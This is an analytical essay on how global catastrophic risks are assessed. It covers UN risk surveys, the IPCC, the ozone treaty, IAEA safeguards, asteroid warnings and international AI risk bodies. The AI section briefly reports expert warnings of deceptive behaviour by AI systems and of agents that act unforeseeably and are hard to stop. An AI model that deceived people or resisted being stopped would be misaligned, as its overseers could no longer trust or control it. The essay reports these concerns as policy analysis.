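| Environmental | Shortages of natural resources; loss of biodiversity; natural hazards; large-scale pollution |

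Climate inaction is missing because respondents thought institutions were better prepared for it than for anything else. The absence of large-scale war is harder to explain. War scored 32.6 for importance and biological risks 32.3, and both scored 4.3 for preparedness, to one decimal place. The UN shaded the area of a chart where importance was high and preparedness low, but gave no exact cut-off. Weapons of mass destruction also fell just outside that area, although they scored slightly higher for importance than AI.

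When the UN asked what hindered better risk management, respondents most often chose weak governance or coordination (1,568 times), followed by a lack of political consensus (1,388) and a lack of trust and accountability (1,026). Inadequate funding came seventh, with 640. Respondents preferred joint action by several governments to any other approach.

The Futures Lab used the results to write four scenarios that run to 2050, none of which begins with a war. In the worst, cooperation breaks down while ice shelves collapse, and flooding and famine follow. In the best, countries and companies end a worldwide cyber failure within hours. The scenarios can help officials think about how one crisis leads to another. But they are poor evidence that cooperation works, because each has a different disaster as well as a different level of cooperation, and the Lab decided in advance that more cooperation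 would lead to a better result.

In the report, Guterres promised to form a team to deal with false information about the UN's work, complete procedures for complex global shocks by December 2025, and publish a second risk report by December 2026. The UN's communications department had begun the work on false information by August 2025, according to Dawn's *UN risk report warns world is unprepared for future crises* (2025). The procedures are meant to guide staff in the UN's own agencies during a crisis, and they can't bind governments.

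### The second edition

Guterres published the second report on 15 September 2026, three months ahead of his deadline. The United Nations had surveyed about 1,300 people in 155 countries, who again assessed 28 risks. The survey ran from 19 February to 24 April, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026), so the results took less than five months to appear this time.

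The biggest change was for war, which rose 16 places in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk to do serious harm, according to Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026). Of those surveyed, 36% expected a large-scale war to affect a significant share of humanity within a year, and 76% within seven years. Segye Ilbo's *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026) reports that war rose from 10th to 4th in importance and AI from 17th to 12th. New pandemics fell from 12th to 20th and biological risks from 11th to 19th.

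Survey respondents still rated climate inaction as the most important risk, so the survey does not support the headline of allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk*. The article itself claims only that war was the one risk in the top six on all four of the survey's measures: importance, imminence, connection with other risks and lack of preparation. War had not been a global vulnerability in the first edition.

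Respondents still thought institutions were better at detecting risks than at reducing them, and least prepared for technological ones. Of the 28 risks, AI ranked 24th for preparedness and cybersecurity breakdown 26th. In a separate question, 86% said funding to reduce risks was inadequate.

### What a perception survey can show

A survey like this measures what its respondents believe. Those beliefs matter because governments pay for protection against dangers that people take seriously, and they are more likely to cooperate if they share the same worries. The first survey found, for example, that respondents in sub-Saharan Africa ranked a new pandemic higher than respondents elsewhere did, which might be useful to someone negotiating the pathogen annex to the WHO's pandemic agreement. The low scores for preparedness in technology also show where international bodies have yet to convince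 the people who work with them.

The ranking can't show how large a risk is. Little seems to have happened between 2024 and 2026 to make a pandemic much less likely, and Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent. Respondents were probably thinking less about COVID-19. The second report warns, according to allAfrica, that some risks have slipped down the list because they are less visible, not because they are less dangerous, and that neglected issues often lose funding as well. A government that used the ranking to set its budget would therefore cut spending on pandemics as people forgot about them.

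The formula for importance also gives rare catastrophes too little weight, as does Britain's risk grid. Suppose one risk has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone by 2050, and another is certain to kill 100,000 people. With eight billion people alive, the first means eight million expected deaths, 80 times as many as the second. But a careful respondent might rate the first 1 for likelihood and 7 for severity, and the second 7 for likelihood and 4 for severity. The first would then score 7 and the second 28.

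Some of the categories are also too broad to separate catastrophes from milder problems. "Natural hazards" covers storms and earthquakes as well as the largest volcanic eruptions. The UN's definition of harm from AI includes inequality, bias, conflict and false information, but not a system that people can no longer control. Respondents who worried about a supereruption or an uncontrolled AI had to choose a category made up mostly of milder problems. The UN defined a global risk as one with a significant negative effect on a large part of humanity, a much lower threshold than the death of 10% of the world's people. This explains how 84% of respondents could say that false information was a global risk already under way.

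In its questionnaire, the UN asked about the "erosion of state authority", meaning a government that can no longer keep order or provide basic services. In the published results, the UN renamed this risk "state sovereignty erosion" and listed it among the five for which institutions are least prepared. A reader could easily conclude that respondents feared interference from outside rather than the collapse of governments from within.

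The choice of respondents affects the results too. In 2024, 46% came from Europe and North America, which have about 14% of the world's people, and only 7% came from Central and Southern Asia, which has about a quarter. The UN invited organisations that already had ties to it, such as companies in its Global Compact and accredited non-governmental groups, so their support for joint action by governments is not very surprising. Respondents needed no specialised knowledge of any particular risk. Each rated preparedness for only five of the 28 risks, so at most about 200 people rated it for any one risk.

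Small differences in opinion can also produce large movements in rank. In 2024, less than one point out of a possible 49 separated the fourth-ranked risk from the eighth. On those scores, a gain of 2.5 points would have lifted war from tenth to fourth. The rise in fear of war is probably real, because it appeared in every region and on several measures, but a move of two or three places elsewhere in the ranking may not reflect a real change in opinion.

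The best-known survey of this kind is private. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) is the 21st in a yearly series from the organisation that hosts business and political leaders at Davos. Its researchers questioned a similar number of people in a different way:

| | UN, first edition | UN, second edition | World Economic Forum, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey dates | February–May 2024 | February–April 2026 | August–September 2025 |
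| Publication | July 2025 | September 2026 | January 2026 |
| Respondents | 1,111 | About 1,300 | Over 1,300 |
| Risks | 28 | 28 | 33 |
| Risk in first place | Climate inaction | Climate inaction | Economic confrontation between states, for 2026 |

For its 2026 ranking, the World Economic Forum had each respondent choose a single risk. "Geoeconomic confrontation", which includes sanctions and trade restrictions, came first with 18%, and armed conflict between or within states came second with 14%. This method picks out whatever is most on people's minds. A danger that every respondent considered the second most serious would get no votes, but it would rank near the top under the UN's system of ratings.

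The period considered affects the rankings too. The World Economic Forum also asked how severe each risk would be over two years and over ten. Harm from AI came 30th of the 33 over two years and fifth over ten, while extreme weather came first over ten. The UN's respondents were considering the years up to 2050, so they may not have disagreed much with the Forum's about climate change, despite the very different headlines. The Forum defines a global risk by harm to a significant share of the world's output, population or natural resources, which includes economic losses that kill nobody. Governments cannot learn from either survey how likely a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is.

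### The missing assessment

The UN now has people who ask others what they fear, write scenarios and count the losses from past disasters. It still has no office that estimates the likelihood and consequences of the main global catastrophic risks, compares them and updates the estimates. The Global Risk Report comes closest to such an assessment. The researchers in Denver estimated likelihood and impact for more than 100 risks before the first survey, but the report contains only the respondents' opinions, not these estimates. The evidence behind the estimates may have been thin, but publishing them with the reasons for them would have let other researchers criticise them and would have taken very few resources.

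The UN understandably prefers a poll of 1,300 people to an official estimate, because an official who estimated the probability of war between two member states would offend two governments that help fund the UN. The lack of a permanent assessor has led to proposals for a new UN Office of Strategic Threats, but it would face the same pressure unless its staff could publish without government clearance.

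Warnings also have no set recipient. The Secretary-General can publish a report or write to the Security Council, but no government has to reply. In many national parliaments, by contrast, ministers must answer a committee's report within a set time. The General Assembly could hold a yearly debate on global risks at which states explained what they had done about them. This would not require a treaty or give the UN any power over its members. States would not be forced to act, but it would be more embarrassing for them to stay silent.

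Money is now a serious constraint. In December 2025 the General Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the year before, and abolished around 2,900 posts. Even the reduced budget depended on members paying their dues. Many had not, and in January 2026 Guterres warned that the organisation could run out of cash by July. The United States, the largest debtor, had just ordered its withdrawal from dozens of international bodies.

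The cuts will probably have only a modest direct effect on foresight work, because little of it depends on the regular budget. Finland, Germany, Norway, Portugal and Singapore paid for the first risk report, the disaster office relies largely on voluntary contributions, and the second report came out ahead of schedule during the crisis. The cuts are likely to do more damage to the departments and agencies that supply the evidence and would have to act on a warning. An organisation short of cash also tends to protect programmes that feed people now, and few people will defend a team that studies disasters that may never happen.

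Voluntary funding is less secure than a mandate, because five governments can lose interest more easily than 193 can agree to change one. The second report was written because Guterres had promised it in the first. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and whether there is a third will depend on his successor.

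## What do bodies built for a single hazard show?

The UN has no permanent body that assesses catastrophic risks as a whole, but some individual hazards already have one. Scientists report to governments on the climate, the ozone layer and approaching asteroids. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency keep track of uranium, and a UN panel is studying the effects of nuclear war. Governments have adopted binding rules within months of some findings but have gone decades without responding to others.

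### The climate panel

In 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to tell governments what scientists knew about global warming. Hundreds of unpaid scientists review thousands of published papers for the panel and summarize the findings, but it does no research of its own. The panel finished its sixth assessment in 2023. The seventh will have one report on the physical science, one on the effects of warming and one on ways to limit it.

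The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) describes how the panel's reports are reviewed and approved. Outside experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the last. Delegates from the panel's 195 member states then approve a short summary for policymakers line by line. Any government can object to a sentence, and the delegates have to find wording that nobody opposes. The scientists attend and can reject wording that the full report doesn't support.

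This process is slow, but it makes the findings hard for governments to disown. News.at's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten* notes that after the arguments over wording, all governments recognise the approved findings as fact. A minister who disputes them at a climate summit is disputing a text that his own government accepted. According to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), the panel's findings contributed to the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and international courts have cited its reports. But the panel can't make anyone act, and carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since its first report in 1990.

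Line-by-line approval also lets governments remove material they find uncomfortable. In 2014 several developing countries objected to graphs that compared the emissions of richer and poorer groups of countries, and delegates cut them from one summary. The graphs stayed in the longer report, which far fewer people read.

Some of the caution comes from the scientists. In 2007 they projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any speeding up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because they knew too little to estimate it. In 2021 the panel could not rule out a rise of almost two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. Assessments limited to what nearly everyone accepts tend to include the least about unlikely but disastrous outcomes, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

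Since early 2024 the panel's members have been unable to agree when to publish the seventh assessment. Robert Vautard, one of the scientists leading the work, says members usually settle such dates in minutes. He and his colleagues proposed to finish all three reports by September 2028, two months before a UN conference at which governments will review progress under the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several other countries want the second and third reports in 2029. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports six failed attempts to agree, the latest in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

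Countries that want the later date say that a hurried process would exclude scientists from poorer countries, who have less money for research and must fit IPCC work around their jobs. Their opponents point out that large oil producers are among the keenest advocates of delay. The concern about exclusion is genuine, but the group of least developed countries itself wants the reports in 2028. Members meeting in Addis Ababa also considered a more direct remedy, paying for two delegates from each developing country instead of one. UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock* reports that this might have raised the cost of finishing the assessment by up to a quarter. The proposal failed because the members couldn't agree on a budget or a timetable.

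The IPCC's budget is small, and most of it comes from voluntary contributions. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* puts the 2027 budget at about 10 million Swiss francs, or about 15,000 francs for each of the panel's 664 authors. Under President Biden the United States gave an average of $1.7 million a year, according to Ekonomim's *İklim krizinin bilimsel hafızasını tutan IPCC, finansman kriziyle karşı karşıya*, but it gave nothing in the first half of 2025 and left the panel in January 2026. The head of the UN Environment Programme warned in March that the panel's fund could run out before the assessment was complete. In Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), the panel's chair, Jim Skea, is more confident because other countries have begun to step in.

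The budget also needs consensus, so governments that disliked the timetable could use the money as leverage. A French diplomatic source told reporters that these governments first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work, then gave way in early December 2026 after China sided with the majority. Delegates still put off funding for some of the meetings that the reports depend on, according to UA.News' *Grupa klimatyczna ONZ odroczyła finansowanie kluczowych spotkań*. They will discuss the dates again in Singapore in March 2027.

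### The ozone treaty

Governments have much less control over the scientists who advise them on the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer. British researchers reported in 1985 that it was thinning drastically over Antarctica every spring. In September 1987, before scientists had firmly established the cause, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

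The protocol requires its members to review the limits at least every four years in light of new evidence. Three panels of experts supply that evidence, one on the state of the ozone layer, one on the effects of ultraviolet light, and one on the technology and cost of replacing harmful chemicals. The scientists agree on the wording of their summary, and no government has to approve it. The protocol also fixes the schedule, so members can't delay a report by arguing about its date, as the climate panel's members have done.

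If the technology panel finds that factories could stop using a chemical ten years earlier than the treaty requires, the members can "adjust" the deadline. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. An adjustment binds every member about six months after formal notice, without ratification, and a country that can't accept it has to leave the treaty. The members need an amendment only to add a new chemical, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

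The parties to the Montreal Protocol used adjustments to tighten the limits on CFCs quickly. In 1990 they agreed that rich countries would end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries got at least ten more years and a fund to help their factories change over, to which donors promised $965 million for 2024–26. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. This gave importing and exporting countries a reason to join, and every UN member state has now joined.

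The treaty has ended about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it controls. In their 2022 assessment, the scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. CFCs also trap heat, so phasing them out has slowed global warming.

National interest helped a great deal, because the United States had good reason to act whatever other countries did. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion over more than a century, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion, or 65 times the cost.

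The treaty has no inspectors, and members report their own production. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that the amount of one banned gas, CFC-11, in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should have been. Somebody had evidently resumed production around 2012. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the new emissions to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions had dropped sharply by 2019. Air monitoring had worked as a form of verification without factory inspections. But it took about six years to expose the cheating, and there were too few monitoring stations elsewhere to locate the rest of the new emissions.

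### The nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, with a more modest aim than the Baruch Plan of 1946. Governments would keep their own reactors, and the agency would help them use nuclear technology while checking that they didn't divert material to weapons. The agency opened in Vienna in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later required all its members without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, known as safeguards.

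A government first declares all its nuclear material and the plants that handle it. Inspectors compare its accounts with what they weigh and measure on site, and leave seals and cameras that reveal whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agency uses a standard amount to judge how much missing material would matter. For highly enriched uranium, this is roughly enough for one bomb, or the quantity that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the part that can sustain an explosion.

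These checks work well for activities a state declares but can miss those it hides. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement. A state that accepts it must report more of its activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force. Iran signed one but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

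The agency's staff write the findings, and no government edits them. A board of 35 countries then decides, normally by majority vote, whether a state has broken its obligations. If so, the board reports the state to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless a permanent member vetoes them.

All this costs far more than writing reports. The agency has a regular budget of somewhat over €400 million a year and spends about two-fifths of it on verification. The IAEA (2025) estimated that monitoring Iran's commitments under the Additional Protocol and the 2015 nuclear deal cost €10.4 million a year, about as much as the entire climate panel costs. Voluntary contributions paid for almost half of the monitoring.

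The agency's record depends heavily on what the state under inspection wants. With the new government's help, inspectors confirmed in the early 1990s that South Africa had dismantled its bombs. In 1992 they found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted, and the board reported the country to the Security Council the next year. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had 13 years' warning but couldn't agree on any measure strong enough to stop it.

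Inspectors can also lose track of material whose quantity they once knew to the nearest hundred grams, as happened in Iran. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were going to visit the plant the next day, but Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites before they could, and the United States soon joined in. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors still don't know exactly where the new plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

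*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working, but Iran has not said what became of its enriched uranium. Before the attack it had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which would need only a little more enrichment for use in weapons. That stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten times the IAEA's standard amount. Libnanews rightly adds that the 440.9-kilogram figure is for June 2025, not the present, and that a failure to verify the stock isn't evidence that Iran has diverted any of it.

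Access improved for a time, and in November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. A new war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. By November 2026 the only recent inspections had been at the Bushehr power station. The agency asked Iran that month for "incremental steps" towards wider access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

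Two days later Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out visits to the bombed sites until the war was over for good. He suggested that the agency wanted to find out how well the American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This claim suits Iran, but an inspector's account of the damage would be useful to the countries that caused it. Other governments may now worry that the information they give inspectors could help an enemy choose its targets.

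Referring Iran to the Security Council adds little leverage. In September 2025 the UN restored six earlier resolutions against Iran, which require it to stop enriching uranium. A year later the United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed that the IAEA's board report Iran's non-compliance to the Council. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) describes this step as procedural. New sanctions would need at least Russia's abstention. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) aligned Iran with a joint statement that Russia had delivered to the same meeting.

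### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers don't need permission to track an asteroid, and any country with a good telescope can check their results. In February 2013, an object about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. Within about a year, two groups that the UN's space committee had recommended began work. The International Asteroid Warning Network links the observatories that find and track asteroids, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies that might have to deflect one.

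Both groups agreed in advance how serious a threat had to be before they would act:

| Chance of impact | Size of the asteroid | Time until impact | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | Over 10 metres | Any | The network notifies governments |
| Above 1% | Over 50 metres | Under 50 years | The planning group begins to study possible missions |
| Above 10% | Over 20 metres | Under 20 years | The network advises countries at risk to prepare on the ground |

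On 27 December 2024 astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. They estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city. The network notified governments on 29 January, after the calculated chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%. The possible places of impact lay along a line from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and Africa to South Asia. The planning group discussed the asteroid in Vienna in early February and decided to wait for better observations. NASA's estimate of the chance of impact reached 3.1% on 18 February, then fell to about 0.004% by 24 February.

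We should expect the estimated chance of impact to rise and then suddenly fall. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of impact is roughly 1%. New observations might shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres with the Earth still on it, which raises the chance to 3.1%. Further observations then shorten the line again, and the Earth is no longer on it. If the calculations are sound, 99 of every 100 asteroids given a 1% chance of impact will miss.

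Publishing the odds as they changed probably alarmed some people unnecessarily, but it also kept governments from hiding the danger or exaggerating it. NASA and the European Space Agency calculated the odds separately and got similar results. Detection was weaker, because the asteroid had passed closest to the Earth two days before anyone saw it. Surveys have found more than 90% of the nearby asteroids over a kilometre wide but fewer than half of those over 140 metres.

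If the odds had kept rising, the arrangements would have become much less clear. Rhodes and Kemp note that only agencies able to contribute to a space mission can join the planning group, although every UN member can discuss the group's work in the General Assembly. The group can recommend a mission but can't order one. Too weak a push might have moved the point of impact from one country to another, and there is no procedure for getting the second country's consent. A nuclear explosion in space, which might be the only option at short notice, would break the 1963 test ban.

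The United States also pays for most of this work. NASA spends around $300 million a year on planetary defence, and its surveys account for the great majority of discoveries. The two groups themselves cost very little.

Mineur and colleagues contrast the 1% rule for asteroids with the lack of any such rule for a collapse of the Atlantic currents that keep Europe mild, which they consider far more likely than an asteroid impact. A rule for the currents would be harder to write. Astronomers can settle most disagreements about an orbit within weeks by observing the asteroid again, but estimates of when the currents might collapse differ by many decades, and preventing a collapse would require much more than one space mission. Governments could still decide now what evidence would make them act.

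### The panel on the effects of nuclear war

The consequences of a nuclear war are even less certain. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues calculated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke had cooled the climate. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, concluded that after a smaller war between India and Pakistan, most of the smoke would stay too low in the atmosphere to cool the planet for long. The cooling depends heavily on how fiercely cities would burn and how high the smoke would rise, which nobody can test directly.

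The UN had not fully studied the effects of nuclear war since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by Ireland and New Zealand, that created an independent scientific panel to do so. The Secretary-General appointed its 21 members in July 2025. They have to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, both regionally and globally, from the first days to the following decades, and say where more research is needed. They write their own conclusions. The panel is temporary and cheap, and has no right to see secret documents or to ask governments about their plans. Its report is due in 2027.

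In the committee vote, 144 countries supported the proposed panel, including China, and 30 abstained, including the United States. Only France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. Britain argued that everyone already knew a nuclear war would be devastating and that a new panel would add nothing. But it matters a great deal to countries without nuclear weapons whether the devastation would be confined to the northern hemisphere or include famine on every continent.

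A more reasonable doubt is whether a better estimate would change what nuclear powers do, since they have kept their weapons through decades of warnings. Some evidence suggests it could. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, later said that American and Russian research on nuclear winter had strongly encouraged him to seek disarmament. But he was already looking for a way out of an arms race that his country could not afford, and the research was only one of several influences. Countries outside a war could also use the panel's findings to decide how much food to store, whether or not anyone disarms.

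### From assessment to action

The five arrangements do different parts of the work:

| | Assess | Warn | Verify | Trigger action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | Volunteer scientists, with summaries approved by governments | A full assessment every five to nine years | No | Informs treaty talks, but creates no duties |
| Ozone panels | Independent experts | A report at least every four years | States report on themselves, and scientists monitor the air | Members can tighten limits for everyone by vote |
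| Atomic energy agency | Its own staff | Regular reports to its board | Inspections, seals and cameras | The board can report a state to the Security Council |
| Asteroid groups | Observatories and space agencies | Notice when the odds pass 1% | Other observatories repeat the calculations | Advice on missions, which no state has to launch |
| Nuclear war panel | 21 independent scientists | One report, due in 2027 | No | None |

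Assessment is the easiest task to arrange. The General Assembly could create the nuclear war panel by majority vote even though three nuclear powers opposed it. Verification costs more and needs either the consent of the state being checked or a signal that outsiders can detect. Only the ozone treaty regularly turns scientific findings into duties for every member.

Comparing the ozone layer with the climate helps to explain why. In both cases, scientists measured a growing amount of gas in the air and warned governments about it. The climate panel's measurements are excellent, so a measurable signal can't be enough for success. The two problems differ in who produces the gas. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, including about a quarter made by the American firm DuPont, whereas carbon dioxide comes from almost every power station, vehicle and steelworks. Manufacturers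 could also replace CFCs at modest cost, while in 1990 nothing could replace coal and oil cheaply. Finally, the United States wanted the ozone treaty and pressed other governments to accept it, but it has repeatedly joined and left climate agreements.

Nuclear inspections have some of the same advantages. Inspectors can weigh uranium, few countries can enrich it, and both superpowers wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Most states had no great wish for a bomb or had an ally's protection instead. Inspections work for those states but fail with a government that sees no adequate substitute for the weapon, as in North Korea. No one produces asteroids, so no industry or army loses anything when astronomers issue a warning. Hardly any of these advantages apply to nuclear war. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but the danger has no advance signal that anyone can measure, and none of the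 nine has found a substitute for deterrence that it trusts.

Five cases can't show how much each of these conditions matters, especially since the ozone treaty had all of them. The treaty's voting rules, which its negotiators chose, also helped. The conditions can also change. DuPont largely stopped looking for CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when it seemed likely again. The prospect of regulation helped produce the cheap substitute that made regulation acceptable. Something similar may be happening slowly with the climate, where subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere helped cut the price of solar panels by about 90% in the 2010s.

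## Who assesses AI risk for the world?

A small number of companies make the most capable AI systems, as was the case with CFCs in the 1980s. Monitoring stations can detect CFCs in the air, but training a dangerous AI system leaves no such trace. Outsiders usually learn what an unreleased system can do only if the developer tells them or lets them test it, and no worldwide body has a right to test these systems.

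Several groups assess AI risk. The UN has a new scientific panel, an international team of experts publishes a yearly safety report, and some governments have institutes that test AI systems. In the autumn of 2026, political leaders repeatedly called for something stronger.

### The UN panel

In the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the 2024 Pact for the Future, governments promised to create a scientific panel on AI. The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution on 26 August 2025. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments.

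In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining over the panel. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have a larger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed anything that might let governments influence the findings. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Governments also limited UN staff to administrative help, because UN agencies compete with one another for work on AI.

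Guterres proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize.

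Four of the panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence, and he notes that critics have accused some of these companies of suppressing unfavourable research. But most of the people who best understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them, so a panel without such members would know less about them. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the panel and left its working methods vague, so much depends on how its members handle conflicts of interest.

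The AI panel reviews existing research and has to report every year, whereas the climate panel takes at least five years to complete a full assessment. The AI panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. That speed leaves outsiders less time to check drafts. Between annual reports, the panel can also publish short "thematic briefs", which receive even less scrutiny.

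The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, including technical progress, the economy, security, human rights and the safety of children. Its central warning is that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, who pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems. He said that science can't guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm, on their own or in the hands of malicious users. He was describing the limits of scientific knowledge, not estimating a probability that a government could compare with the risk of a pandemic.

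The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). It deals with AI agents, systems that can browse the web, buy things or write and run software without a person approving each step. TecnoAndroid reports that the panel advised governments to introduce protections without waiting for researchers to explain exactly how and why accidents with agents happen. The panel worries most about an advanced agent that behaves in ways its makers did not foresee and that nobody can easily stop.

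### The Safety Report and the testing institutes

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which about 30 governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second, by more than 100 experts, in February 2026. The report focuses on general-purpose systems such as those behind chatbots. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the threats in the report as ranging from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of control.

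The Safety Report and the UN panel both rely mainly on existing research and are led by the same scientist, so they are likely to reach many of the same conclusions. The Safety Report covers dangers in more technical detail. The panel also covers AI's benefits and its effects on society, and it answers to an Assembly in which every country has a vote.

Government institutes can run their own tests. Britain set up the first in 2023, and the United States soon followed. In late 2024 the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, under voluntary agreements with the company. That November the American government launched a network through which such institutes compare their methods and run joint tests. In 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from its name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

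| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | Institutes' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | American government, 2024 |
| Participants | 40 experts serving as individuals | Over 100 experts, with advisers from about 30 countries | Institutes from nine countries and the European Union |
| Main work | A yearly report on benefits and risks, plus short briefs | A yearly report on the risks of general-purpose AI | Test methods and joint tests |
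| Tests models itself | No | No | Yes, through its members |
| United States | Voted against the members' appointment | Backed the first edition but not the second | Founding member |
| China | Voted for the members' appointment | Takes part | Not a member |

The institutes have the most direct knowledge of new systems, but China and most developing countries are outside their network. The UN panel includes experts from every region, but it must wait for others to publish the evidence.

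### Evidence that may come too late

Governments need evidence to govern AI well, but clear proof of a danger may arrive only when it is too late to prevent it. The UN panel identifies this problem, which is a version of the one Collingridge described in 1980. The Safety Report had called it the "evidence dilemma" in January 2025. Better science can't entirely solve it, and it is especially severe for AI because a company can produce a more capable model within months, governments usually need years to agree on a rule, and nobody can take back a released model.

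Whether governments should wait depends on how much harm they could still prevent later. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If the danger is real, it will do $50 billion of damage, and taking the precaution now would prevent all of it. Acting now gains $4 billion on average (10% of $50 billion, minus the $1 billion cost).

If governments wait until they know whether the danger is real, they spend the money only when they need to. But they can prevent only a fraction f of the damage, so the average gain is 0.1 × (50f − 1) billion dollars. If f is 90%, waiting gains $4.4 billion and is the better choice. If f is 50%, it gains only $2.4 billion. Waiting and acting now are equally good when f is 82%. More generally, for a danger with probability q, damage L and a precaution that costs C, acting now is better when q(1 − f)L > (1 − q)C.

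The calculation also shows why a sceptic might accept that the danger is serious and still prefer to wait, since rules written early may address the wrong problem. If early action by governments has only a 50% chance of making the precaution work, acting now gains $1.5 billion, and waiting is better whenever later action could still prevent more than 32% of the damage. So the panel's advice on agents is strongest for precautions that would help in many kinds of accident, such as a reliable way to shut an agent down.

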